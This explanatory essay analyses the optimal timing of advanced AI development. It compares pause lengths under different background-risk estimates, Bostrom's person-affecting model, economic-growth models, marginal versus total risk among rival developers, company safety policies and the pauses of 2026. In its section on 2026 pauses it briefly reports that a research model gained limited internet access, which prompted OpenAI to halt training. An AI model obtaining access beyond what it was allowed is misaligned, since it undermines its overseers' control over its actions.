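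Barnett thought AI would be more like the German case. Nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe, so a government that demanded proof might wait for decades. The overhang would also grow every year, making it more frightening to end the pause. He argued that keeping AI from everyone for so long would probably require a world government with very intrusive surveillance powers, because small groups would eventually be able to afford to train an AI.

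A pause that lasts too long is importantly different from one that never ends. Suppose a pause lasts fifty years, with the AI risk starting at 20% and falling by 10% a year. With Ord's background figures, the chance of success is 95%, almost as high as after the best wait and far higher than the 80% from building at once. With Alexander's, it is 77%, slightly lower than from building at once. Barnett's fear of a pause lasting several decades is therefore a strong objection only for people who think the background risk is high.

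A permanent pause is much worse, because in the model it reduces the chance of success to zero. A planned five-year pause is better than building at once only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 7% with Alexander's figures, or 8.5% with Ord's. These limits apply to the combined chance of a permanent pause and of the danger Belrose considered decisive, that the institutions enforcing a global pause would turn into a permanent tyranny. If each had a 4% chance, for a total of 8%, the pause would be worse than building at once with Alexander's figures and only slightly better with Ord's.

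Alexander thought in 2023 that it was silly to worry that an AI pause would lead to world dictatorship, because treaties that fail usually do so because countries don't sign them or they don't work. He took the possibility of a very long pause more seriously, observing that California had effectively banned building houses without becoming a police state, which would have surprised people a century ago.

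Supporters of a pause can reduce the risk that it becomes permanent by writing an end date into the law, so that legislators have to vote to continue it. A later government could still renew the law indefinitely, and an automatic end date brings back the risk of the pause ending abruptly.

### Why Alexander still favours a pause

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander says the other dangers during a thirty-year pause add up to almost as much risk as the 20% he assigns to AI. He still thinks the pause would probably do more good than harm, partly because it might reduce the risk of lesser catastrophes such as dictatorship, and partly because it might not last thirty years. He calls shorter pauses, of about five years, "no-brainers".

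His background figures let us check this. The table shows how much a pause of each length would have to lower the 20% AI risk to be better than building immediately.

| Length of pause | Chance of another catastrophe during it | AI risk must fall from 20% to below |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.5% | 17.9% |
| 14 years | 6.9% | 14.0% |
| 30 years | 14.3% | 6.7% |

A five-year pause is an obvious choice only if it is very likely to cut AI risk by at least two percentage points. Alexander estimates a 20-point difference between a really good alignment team with plenty of computing power and years to work, and a mediocre team rushed by its company. If a pause gave researchers even a quarter of that benefit, five years would be well worth it. But he also thinks a pause would help alignment only "a little". If it left AI risk at 18%, a five-year pause would roughly break even, and a thirty-year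 pause would lower the chance of success from 80% to 70%. His support for the longer pause therefore has to rest largely on the lesser catastrophes, which this calculation leaves out.

If the AI risk instead fell by 10% a year, both pauses would be better than building immediately. The chance of success would be 86% after a five-year pause and 85% after a thirty-year pause, so the extra twenty-five years would not improve the odds.

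Alexander prefers a slowdown to a complete stop. The United States and China would monitor each other's data centres and limit training to an agreed pace, so that researchers could test each generation of AI thoroughly before release. He thinks this could give people 20 to 50 more years, though they would not have to use them all. He fears that the most uncompromising activism could produce a badly designed pause that creates an overhang or gives the lead to countries that don't take part. He still describes himself as "nervously but committedly" supporting the campaign for a pause.

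### How long a pause could hold

In 2026, Carlsmith made perhaps the most careful case for a pause. He assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year, slightly above Ord's, so waiting is worthwhile if each year of delay lowers AI risk by about 0.1 percentage points. He thinks researchers could easily achieve that for several years, though perhaps not for decades. In an ideal world where everyone complied and could restart sensibly, he would expect a delay of at least a few years. Bostrom applies a similar test in his 2026 models, using people's ordinary risk of death, and the recommended delays are usually much shorter.

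Carlsmith's biggest doubt about the ideal case is that existing AI might make the paused world much more dangerous, for example by helping more people make bioweapons. The background hazard would have to rise a long way to reverse the answer. With an AI risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, building at once is best only if the hazard is above 2.5% a year, which is more than 90% over a century. If the AI risk falls by only 1% a year, a hazard of 0.25% a year is enough.

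He also criticises some supporters of a pause for demanding something close to proof of safety before it ends. Suppose governments insisted on an AI risk of 0.1%. Starting from 20% and falling by 10% a year, the risk would take 53 years to reach that level. With Ord's background figures, the chance of success would be 95%, about one point below the best possible. With Alexander's, it would be 76%, lower than if people had built AI at once. A fixed standard can't be right for both forecasters, because the right time to stop waiting depends on the background risk and on how fast safety research is still improving.

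Carlsmith's main objections to a pause are practical. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance keeps falling, and by one estimate he cites, it halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leading developers' computing power could match their paused systems in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. This progress would probably slow during a pause, but inspectors can't find new algorithms as easily as they can find data centres. Carlsmith also worries that the measures needed to stop secret projects would concentrate power in one country or coalition. He thinks a large group of countries could probably enforce a pause for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

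A growing stock of computing power shortens the time available too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two rival countries, each of which would like to develop AI secretly while the other waits. As computing power grows, a country that cheats needs less time to get ahead, so each country has to spend more on monitoring. In the paper's example, both countries stop finding the agreement worthwhile after about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends this to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 32. The numbers are illustrative, but all are well short of the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, in the AI Futures Project's "Plan A". Limits on the growth of computing power would let such an agreement last longer.

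If enforcement fails within a few years, the choice between Ord's and Alexander's background figures matters less when safety research is fast. If research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year, the best wait is 31 years with Ord's figures and 14 with Alexander's, and both are longer than Carlsmith is confident anyone could enforce. When research is slow, the background risk can determine whether a pause helps at all. If the AI risk is 20% and research removes only 1% of it each year, even a two-year pause slightly raises the chance of success with Ord's figures and slightly lowers it with Alexander's.

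## Counting ordinary deaths in the baseline

None of the waits calculated so far take into account the many deaths from heart disease, cancer and old age that would occur during the delay. These deaths don't threaten humanity's survival, so they are not part of the background risk. But they matter a great deal on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Without advanced AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century may be about 8%, but any adult now alive has a close to 100% chance of dying in that time.

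Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses ordinary deaths as the baseline. He answers the title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since about 170,000 people die every day.

He therefore compares AI development to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette, which anyone can safely refuse to play. Without the operation, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but success brings many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die while waiting.

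### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine ends ageing, and everyone has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. That gives an average of about 1,400 more years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

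(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

The general formula uses the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, *m*₀ and *m*₁, and the quality of life before and after, *q*₀ and *q*₁. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

| Average years left after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
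|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Most of the 97% therefore comes from the assumption that superintelligence ends ageing. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he picked the figure 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when AI risk is quite high.

The thresholds also assume that everybody gets the treatment, and one commenter suggested that perhaps only billionaires would. If one person in a hundred had 1,400 years left and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold would fall to about 25%. The other 99% of people would be risking their lives for a treatment that only benefits others.

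Bostrom's *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone or, more generally, the share of humanity he would expect it to kill. It leaves out existential catastrophes that people survive. Paul Christiano's 2023 estimate of 20% for the death of most humans is therefore closer to what *x* measures than his 46% for an irreversibly worse future.

### The best time to launch

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Suppose that each year of research removes a fraction *g* of the remaining AI risk. The equivalent continuous rate is *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), and a starting risk of *p*₀ falls to *p*₀e^(−*rt*) after *t* years. The expected remaining life of people now alive is then

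*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first part is the time that people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. *E*(*t*) is highest at

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once.

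An average of 40 years left to live corresponds to a constant death rate *m*₀ of 2.5% a year, and *m*₁ is about 0.07%. If research removes 10% of the AI risk each year, *r* is 0.105 and the expression in brackets is 5.37 × *p*₀. For a starting risk of 20%, that is 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by *r* gives 0.67 years, or about eight months. For a starting risk of 50%, the same steps give 9.4 years.

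In both cases, the launch comes when the AI risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) = 18.6%

This has almost the same form as Binder's threshold, but it uses the death rate instead of the rate of existential catastrophe. The table compares the two, using the same safety progress and an existential hazard of 0.1% a year, slightly above the rate that Ord's estimates imply.

| | Counting only existential catastrophe | Counting every death |
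|---|---|---|
| Yearly background rate | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Highest acceptable AI risk | 0.9% | 18.6% |
| Best wait from a 20% AI risk | 29 years | 8 months |
| Best wait from a 50% AI risk | 38 years | 9.4 years |

Both columns use the same assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how fast it becomes safer. The acceptable risk is about twenty times as high in the second column because the background rate is 25 times as high.

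If the AI risk starts at 20%, waiting 29 years instead of eight months would raise humanity's chance of long-run survival from about 81% to 96%. But the average remaining life of people now alive would fall from about 1,120 years to 690, and about half of them would die before the launch. Two people who agree on these numbers could still want launch dates almost thirty years apart.

Disagreements about the existential background risk matter much less when the baseline includes ordinary deaths. Adding Ord's hazard to the 2.5% death rate raises the acceptable AI risk from 18.6% to 19.2%, and adding the hazard implied by Scott Alexander's 2026 figures raises it to 21.7%. When the baseline included only existential catastrophe, the same two estimates gave acceptable risks of 0.9% and 4.9%.

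### How many people would die during a delay?

The 2.5% is too high for a short delay. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or just under 0.8% of the world's population. His model also spreads deaths evenly over time, but most come in old age. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so a year's delay hardly reduces that person's chance of living to see the launch.

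At a death rate of 0.8%, the highest acceptable AI risk would be about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait would be nearly eleven years instead of eight months. The exact wait would be a little shorter, because the people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. Counting ordinary deaths still favors launching much sooner than counting only existential catastrophe does, but it no longer supports launching within the year at a 20% risk.

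The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, as prioritarians recommend, he thinks the best date for everyone moves earlier.

One opposing view is that a life is complete at about seventy, so extra centuries add little. This view would favour the young and a later launch. Bostrom thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a year of life they would trade for excellent health. Over two in three would part with no more than a month.

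### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom adds complications to the model one at a time. The table shows the best wait if research removes 10% of the AI risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it, including the 2.5% death rate.

| Assumption added | From a 20% AI risk | From a 50% AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
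| Life after success is twice as good | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting favours a later launch because most of the 1,400 years lie far in the future. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. A better life after success favours an earlier launch. But even if that life were infinitely good, waiting would be best at any AI risk above about 34%, because it would still improve people's chances of reaching that life.

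Risk aversion means that each extra year of life adds less value than the one before. Bostrom uses a typical level of risk aversion from health economics, at which a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much. This lengthens the waits only slightly.

He then drops the assumption that AI becomes safer at a steady rate. Researchers can't test a superintelligence before it exists, so he expects safety work to progress fastest just after a system is ready and before its release. In his main scenarios, research removes 70% of the risk a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A pause of 1.3 years would then cut the risk by almost half. Many of his best pauses last exactly 0.3 or 1.3 years because progress slows at those points.

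Suppose the system will be ready in five years, and safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause once the system is ready is about nine months. For a 50% risk, it is 1.3 years. If people could also shorten the five-year wait, the best plan for both risks would be to skip it entirely and then pause for 1.3 years. For an 80% risk, it would be better not to shorten the wait.

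This advice to hurry assumes that rushing doesn't reduce the burst of safety progress during the pause. If the five years would have produced methods that researchers need during the pause, rushing would do more harm than the model accounts for.

Tests can also show whether a system is ready. Bostrom supposes that the initial risk is unknown but takes one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and that a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four tests out of five on average. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk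 from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the earlier launch is worth the extra danger.

Bostrom's practical conclusion is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

### Future generations

Bostrom had previously written mostly from an impersonal perspective, which also counts everyone who might live in the future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. If humanity could flourish for billions of years, such a delay would use up less than 1% of that future, whereas extinction would eliminate all of it. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves the impersonal analysis for later work.

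Many commenters thought this omission undermined the whole exercise. One pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another wrote that the surgery analogy does not hold because a failed operation kills only the patient, while a failed superintelligence would also prevent all later generations from existing.

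Bostrom replied that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible ethical view, or one of several theories given influence in a "moral parliament."

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* defends a focus on people alive today. It argues that we can reliably predict only short-term consequences, so it would be wrong to impose massive, concrete harms on living people for speculative benefits in the far future. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts of how a delay would change society in the year 3000, but a weaker reason to ignore extinction, because extinction's long-term effect is certain even though its probability isn't.

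Bostrom's results change a lot if people care even a little about future generations. One commenter reran his timing model assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for them. With a 20% AI risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to eleven years, and people could still expect about 1,000 more years of life.

A compromise between the two views gives a similar result. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the share of existing people who live to see a successful launch and to humanity's chance of survival. If the AI risk starts at 20%, with a 2.5% death rate and a 0.1% existential hazard, the best wait is about six years, by which time the AI risk has fallen to about 10%.

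### What people want besides a longer life

Even people alive today care about more than how long they live. Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that they want to live in a world they understand. He thought the paper gave the patient's decision to a planner who counts only life-years.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, and in the paper he suggests that the two might roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world, which is already largely a mystery to most of them. He said the wish for the world not to end belongs in the separate analysis of existential risk. But people alive now hold that wish, so even a person-affecting view could include it. His model leaves it out because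 it measures people's interests in years and quality of life.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, thinks the average person would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, though he cites no survey. People might refuse out of concern for others, or because they don't believe anyone will live that long. In the second case, they would be disagreeing with Bostrom's factual assumptions rather than his values.

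Häggström also objects that the paper says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom partly addresses this in his answer to Kulveit, where he says that a heart patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the options. Similarly, he says, people can study the consequences of a launch date regardless of who should choose it. He expects the decision to come from processes that are not "maximally legitimate". If he is right, a calculation showing that people would gain on average cannot replace their agreement.

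Another commenter compared two bargains. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, it is certain that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Expected life-years are the same in both. Most people would find the second bargain horrifying, yet it leaves survivors who could have children. The commenter concluded that the first must be even worse.

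Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises if the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include other considerations. He added that killing a random part of humanity might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes had the same value.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom's baseline also assumes that people keep dying at today's rate unless someone builds superintelligence, but ordinary medicine might lower that rate. If it doubled average remaining life from 40 years to 80, the highest acceptable AI risk would fall from 18.6% to 10%, and the best delay when the risk starts at 20% would grow from eight months to 6.6 years.

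Bostrom acknowledges this, and adds that expecting a breakthrough could justify waiting even before it arrives. Suppose people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. A fifty-year delay would then involve about as much risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now, because each of the last 45 years would be a tenth as dangerous.

One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models AI safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has so far been slow, and that expensive treatments might not reach enough people to change the global death rate. He also discussed cryonics, which freezes people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. He thinks there is at least a decent chance that it already works, but hardly anybody signs up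 for it.

He hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, and he considers this another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. If a treaty keeps the models of late 2026 in use, the baseline should include whatever those models contribute to medicine.

AI could also raise the death rate before superintelligence arrives, for example by spreading the ability to make bioweapons. Bostrom thinks a sudden change in the death rate at that stage is more likely to be an increase, since new medicines need long trials. In the scenario with five years to go, at a 20% risk, doubling the death rate shortens the best pause from nine months to less than four.

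### Is it policy advice?

The paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and it lists fourteen ways in which a pause or a campaign for one could backfire. Kulveit and Häggström both expect people to use it as policy advice anyway. They describe this as a motte-and-bailey, which means promoting a bold claim (here, that the world should hurry) and retreating to a modest one when challenged (that life expectancy would rise on certain assumptions). Häggström writes that the prospect of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he names Dario Amodei as a reader it might encourage to go faster.

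Bostrom conceded to Kulveit that such misuse was plausible, and said that he had no comparative advantage in keeping a message simple. The paper's subtitle specifies "Existing People", and the second sentence of its abstract mentions the person-affecting stance. But the abstract's first sentence and the paper's conclusion both compare superintelligence to surgery without stating that condition. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) shared the abstract with readers of an economics blog. The surgery analogy and the 97% figure both depend on the person-affecting assumption, so readers who remember only the analogy or the figure will miss a necessary condition.

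### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Chad Jones counts a different cost of doing without AI, which is slower economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner can switch on an AI that makes people rapidly richer but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The planner has to decide how long to leave it on. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have more to lose as they grow richer. In the simplest version, the planner should switch the AI off once a year of life is worth

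growth rate / yearly extinction risk

times a year's consumption. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times the average person's yearly consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner should stop when that figure reaches ten.

How long the planner leaves the AI on depends on γ, which measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption. At γ = 1, the planner leaves it on for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the planner turns it off after about four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%.

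Jones finds that the planner will tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Someone who is already rich may gain almost nothing from more consumption but still gain a great deal from living longer. Suppose such a person discounts the future by 1% a year and faces a constant 1% yearly chance of death. Halving that chance raises the discounted value of their remaining life by a third, enough to offset a one-off 25% risk of immediate death.

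Bostrom also cites an extension of this model by Tom Houlden, who changed the baseline. In Jones's simplest version, the economy stops growing when the AI is off. Houlden assumed it would still grow by 2% a year. In one case, this cut the best running time from 37 years to 15.

He also allowed the planner to pause before switching the AI on, so that researchers could make it safer. In most of his cases, a six-month pause that cut the yearly extinction risk by 5% or 10% of its value did more harm than good, because it delayed the growth. When he let the planner choose the length of the pause, his original results showed pauses only where risk fell quickly and the planner either discounted the future only slightly or kept valuing extra consumption. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind those results. The code had selected the best pause among similar ones without checking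 whether a very different pause would be better. The corrected code found worthwhile pauses that the original had missed.

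## The baseline for a single company or country

The baseline for a single company is a world in which other people build advanced AI, because its competitors will carry on if it stops. A single country is in much the same position, although its government can stop every developer inside its borders. All the world's governments acting together could choose a world without advanced AI.

The marginal risk of one actor's decision to build advanced AI is the total risk if the actor goes ahead minus the total risk if it stops and the others respond however they would. The baseline for net risk is instead a world where nobody builds advanced AI. A company's marginal risk can therefore be tiny even if the industry is very dangerous, and it can be negative if the company makes its competitors safer.

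### A term from the debate over open models

The term became common in AI policy through a debate about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces it to a policy brief by Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and others, who urged people to compare the risk of open models with that of closed models or older technologies. For example, a language model that accurately describes dangerous pathogens may add little danger if the same information is already on the web.

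*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into six steps. An analyst should name the threat and the likely attackers, estimate the risk without open models, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the risk that open models add, consider how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. Six of seven earlier studies of misuse left at least one step incomplete.

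Kapoor and colleagues judged, on the evidence of early 2024, that open models added little to the danger from automated searches for software flaws but considerably to the problem of fake sexual images of real people. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safe, since users can often get around those models' safeguards too.

Their framework covers deliberate misuse but not AI takeover. It also isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk.

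The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, also uses the term for the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. It warns that small increases can add up. If twenty releases in a row each add half a percentage point, they add ten points in total, but no single release looks important because each one becomes part of the baseline for the next. That baseline can even include a company's own previous model.

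*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the marginal risk of open-weight models, meaning the risk they add compared with closed ones, is still unclear.

### Five developers and a 20% risk

Suppose five developers are racing to build advanced AI and together create a 20% risk of catastrophe. If any one of them withdraws, the risk falls only to 19%, because the other four will soon build much the same thing. Each developer can truthfully say that its marginal risk is one percentage point. These marginal risks add up to only five percentage points, although the developers could avoid all 20 by stopping together.

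The other 15 points appear only as more developers leave. The table shows one pattern that fits the example.

| Developers still building | Total risk | Reduction if one more stops |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1 point |
| 4 | 19% | 2 points |
| 3 | 17% | 3 points |
| 2 | 14% | 5 points |
| 1 | 9% | 9 points |
| 0 | 0% | – |

Overlap between the risks explains only a little of the gap. If the five developers carried equal and independent risks of about 4.4% each, the total would fall from 20% to about 16.4% when one withdrew. Here it falls only to 19% because competitors replace the developer that leaves.

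A fair way to divide responsibility is to average each developer's effect over every order in which the five might withdraw. Economists call this average the Shapley value, and here it is four points for each developer. If one developer stopped tomorrow, the probability would still change by only one point, so the Shapley value is not a forecast of that effect.

The difference matters for agreements. Suppose each developer would give up its project only if the risk fell by at least four points in return. None would stop alone, but all five would accept a deal in which everyone stops, because each would get a 20-point reduction for giving up one project. A deal among only four would still cut the risk to 9%, a reduction of 11 points, which is nearly three times the sum of the four members' marginal risks.

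A smaller deal might also grow. Once three developers have stopped, either of the other two could remove five points by stopping, which is enough under the four-point rule. But being one of the last two developers would probably be very profitable, so they might demand more than four points. An agreement would therefore need monitoring even if every member sincerely preferred it to the race.

The example also assumes that all five developers are equally careful. If the most careful developer left, the risk could rise from 20% to 21%, for instance because the others relied on its safety research. Its marginal risk would then be −1 percentage point, and halting unilaterally would do harm. Every developer may believe this about itself, but they can't all be more careful than average.

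### What the companies promise

Anthropic used to promise an absolute limit on risk. Under version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Early versions committed it to pausing if the measures were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

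Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. In the version in force since 8 July, the company separates what it will do by itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

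Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he accepts that the company was responsible for giving a different impression.

The policy still addresses absolute risk, but through reporting requirements. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses "significant risks in absolute terms", even if its marginal contribution is small. If the company finds the industry-wide risk high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors, state the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If its small share is a major reason for going ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight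 body, must both approve the risk report.

Anthropic also promises that in two situations it will delay its most capable models, meaning those that could replace its entire research staff or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
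- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Both promises also require good evidence about competitors, so doubt about competitors favours going ahead. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, but does not commit to doing so.

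The other two companies' safety policies took rivals' behavior into account by 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presented its measures as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that whether the company adopted them might depend on what others did. Both documents predate the events of 2026, and OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules.

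OpenAI's condition about overall risk is a marginal test, so it has the same weakness as the test in the five-developer example. Each company might relax its safeguards without meaningfully raising overall risk, even if together they raised it a great deal.

### Three kinds of pause

In his paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. A leading company can use its lead to take extra precautions, a government can impose a moratorium, or many countries can agree on a prohibition. Each has a different baseline because different developers would continue. The last column of the table shows the effect in the five-developer example if everyone covered by the decision stopped for good, assuming that three of the five developers are in one country.

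| Who decides | Who carries on | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company | The other four developers | 1 point |
| The government of the country with three developers | The two developers abroad | 6 points |
| All countries together | Nobody, if enforcement works | 20 points |

The government removes six points of risk, although the three marginal risks in its country add up to only three points. The 20 points in the last row do not include the background risk during the ban or any risk from enforcing it.

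A company that uses its lead for safety work finishes its system, delays deployment, and deploys when a competitor catches up. Suppose it is three months ahead and its system has a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe. If safety work removes 10% of the risk a year, three months would cut it only to 19.5%. At the rate of 70% a year that Bostrom assumes just after a system is ready, the risk would fall to 14.8%. Competitors' systems would still bring their own risks, unless the leader shared what it had learned or used its AI to protect people from them.

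Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends on its own. If the case for caution is very clear, the next company might also agree to stop. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and he puts the lead at "a small number of months".

A national moratorium can last longer, but it might exempt military projects, which would move AI work into a more secretive setting and make a coup easier. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is less likely to last too long if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if it results from a popular movement against AI.

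An international ban could avoid the military exemption by covering every project and checking that members comply. A strict ban leaves nowhere for development to continue, so it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Under a loose ban, development continues in the least cooperative countries or in secret. Bostrom also describes a limited deal, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres are idle. This would suit a close race, in which neither side is far enough ahead to pause alone.

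### Pauses in 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. In a November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

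These cases count against the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. OpenAI stopped voluntarily, with no law or agreement requiring its competitors to do the same. But the cases provide little evidence about how competitors respond, because neither pause lasted more than two weeks and companies plan training runs and releases months ahead. A competitor's October release would probably have happened then anyway. The cases also don't show that a company would accept a long delay, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

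Anthropic then delayed the start of main training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). It also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for a slowdown in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so the order of events doesn't show that Anthropic was following OpenAI's example.

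*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the pause. Investors may have expected a short delay to cost the company little, although share prices move for many reasons. If short delays do cost little, a developer needs less assurance about its competitors before agreeing to one.

### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

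This argument is a prediction about what happens after one developer stops. It is reasonable if competitors are close behind, have the money and chips they need, and would build a similar system whatever the leader did. It is strongest for a developer in the middle of the field, whose departure would make little difference.

Even then, the date the replacement arrives matters. Suppose that the AI risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and that a replacement would be equally safe for its date. If the replacement arrives six months later, the risk falls to about 19%, so the leader's marginal risk is one point, as in the five-developer example. If it arrives two years later, the risk falls to 16.2% and the marginal risk is almost four points. These figures leave out the background risk, which at Ord's rate would add less than 0.2 points over two years. The leader can therefore have a good reason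 to stop even if someone else will build the AI.

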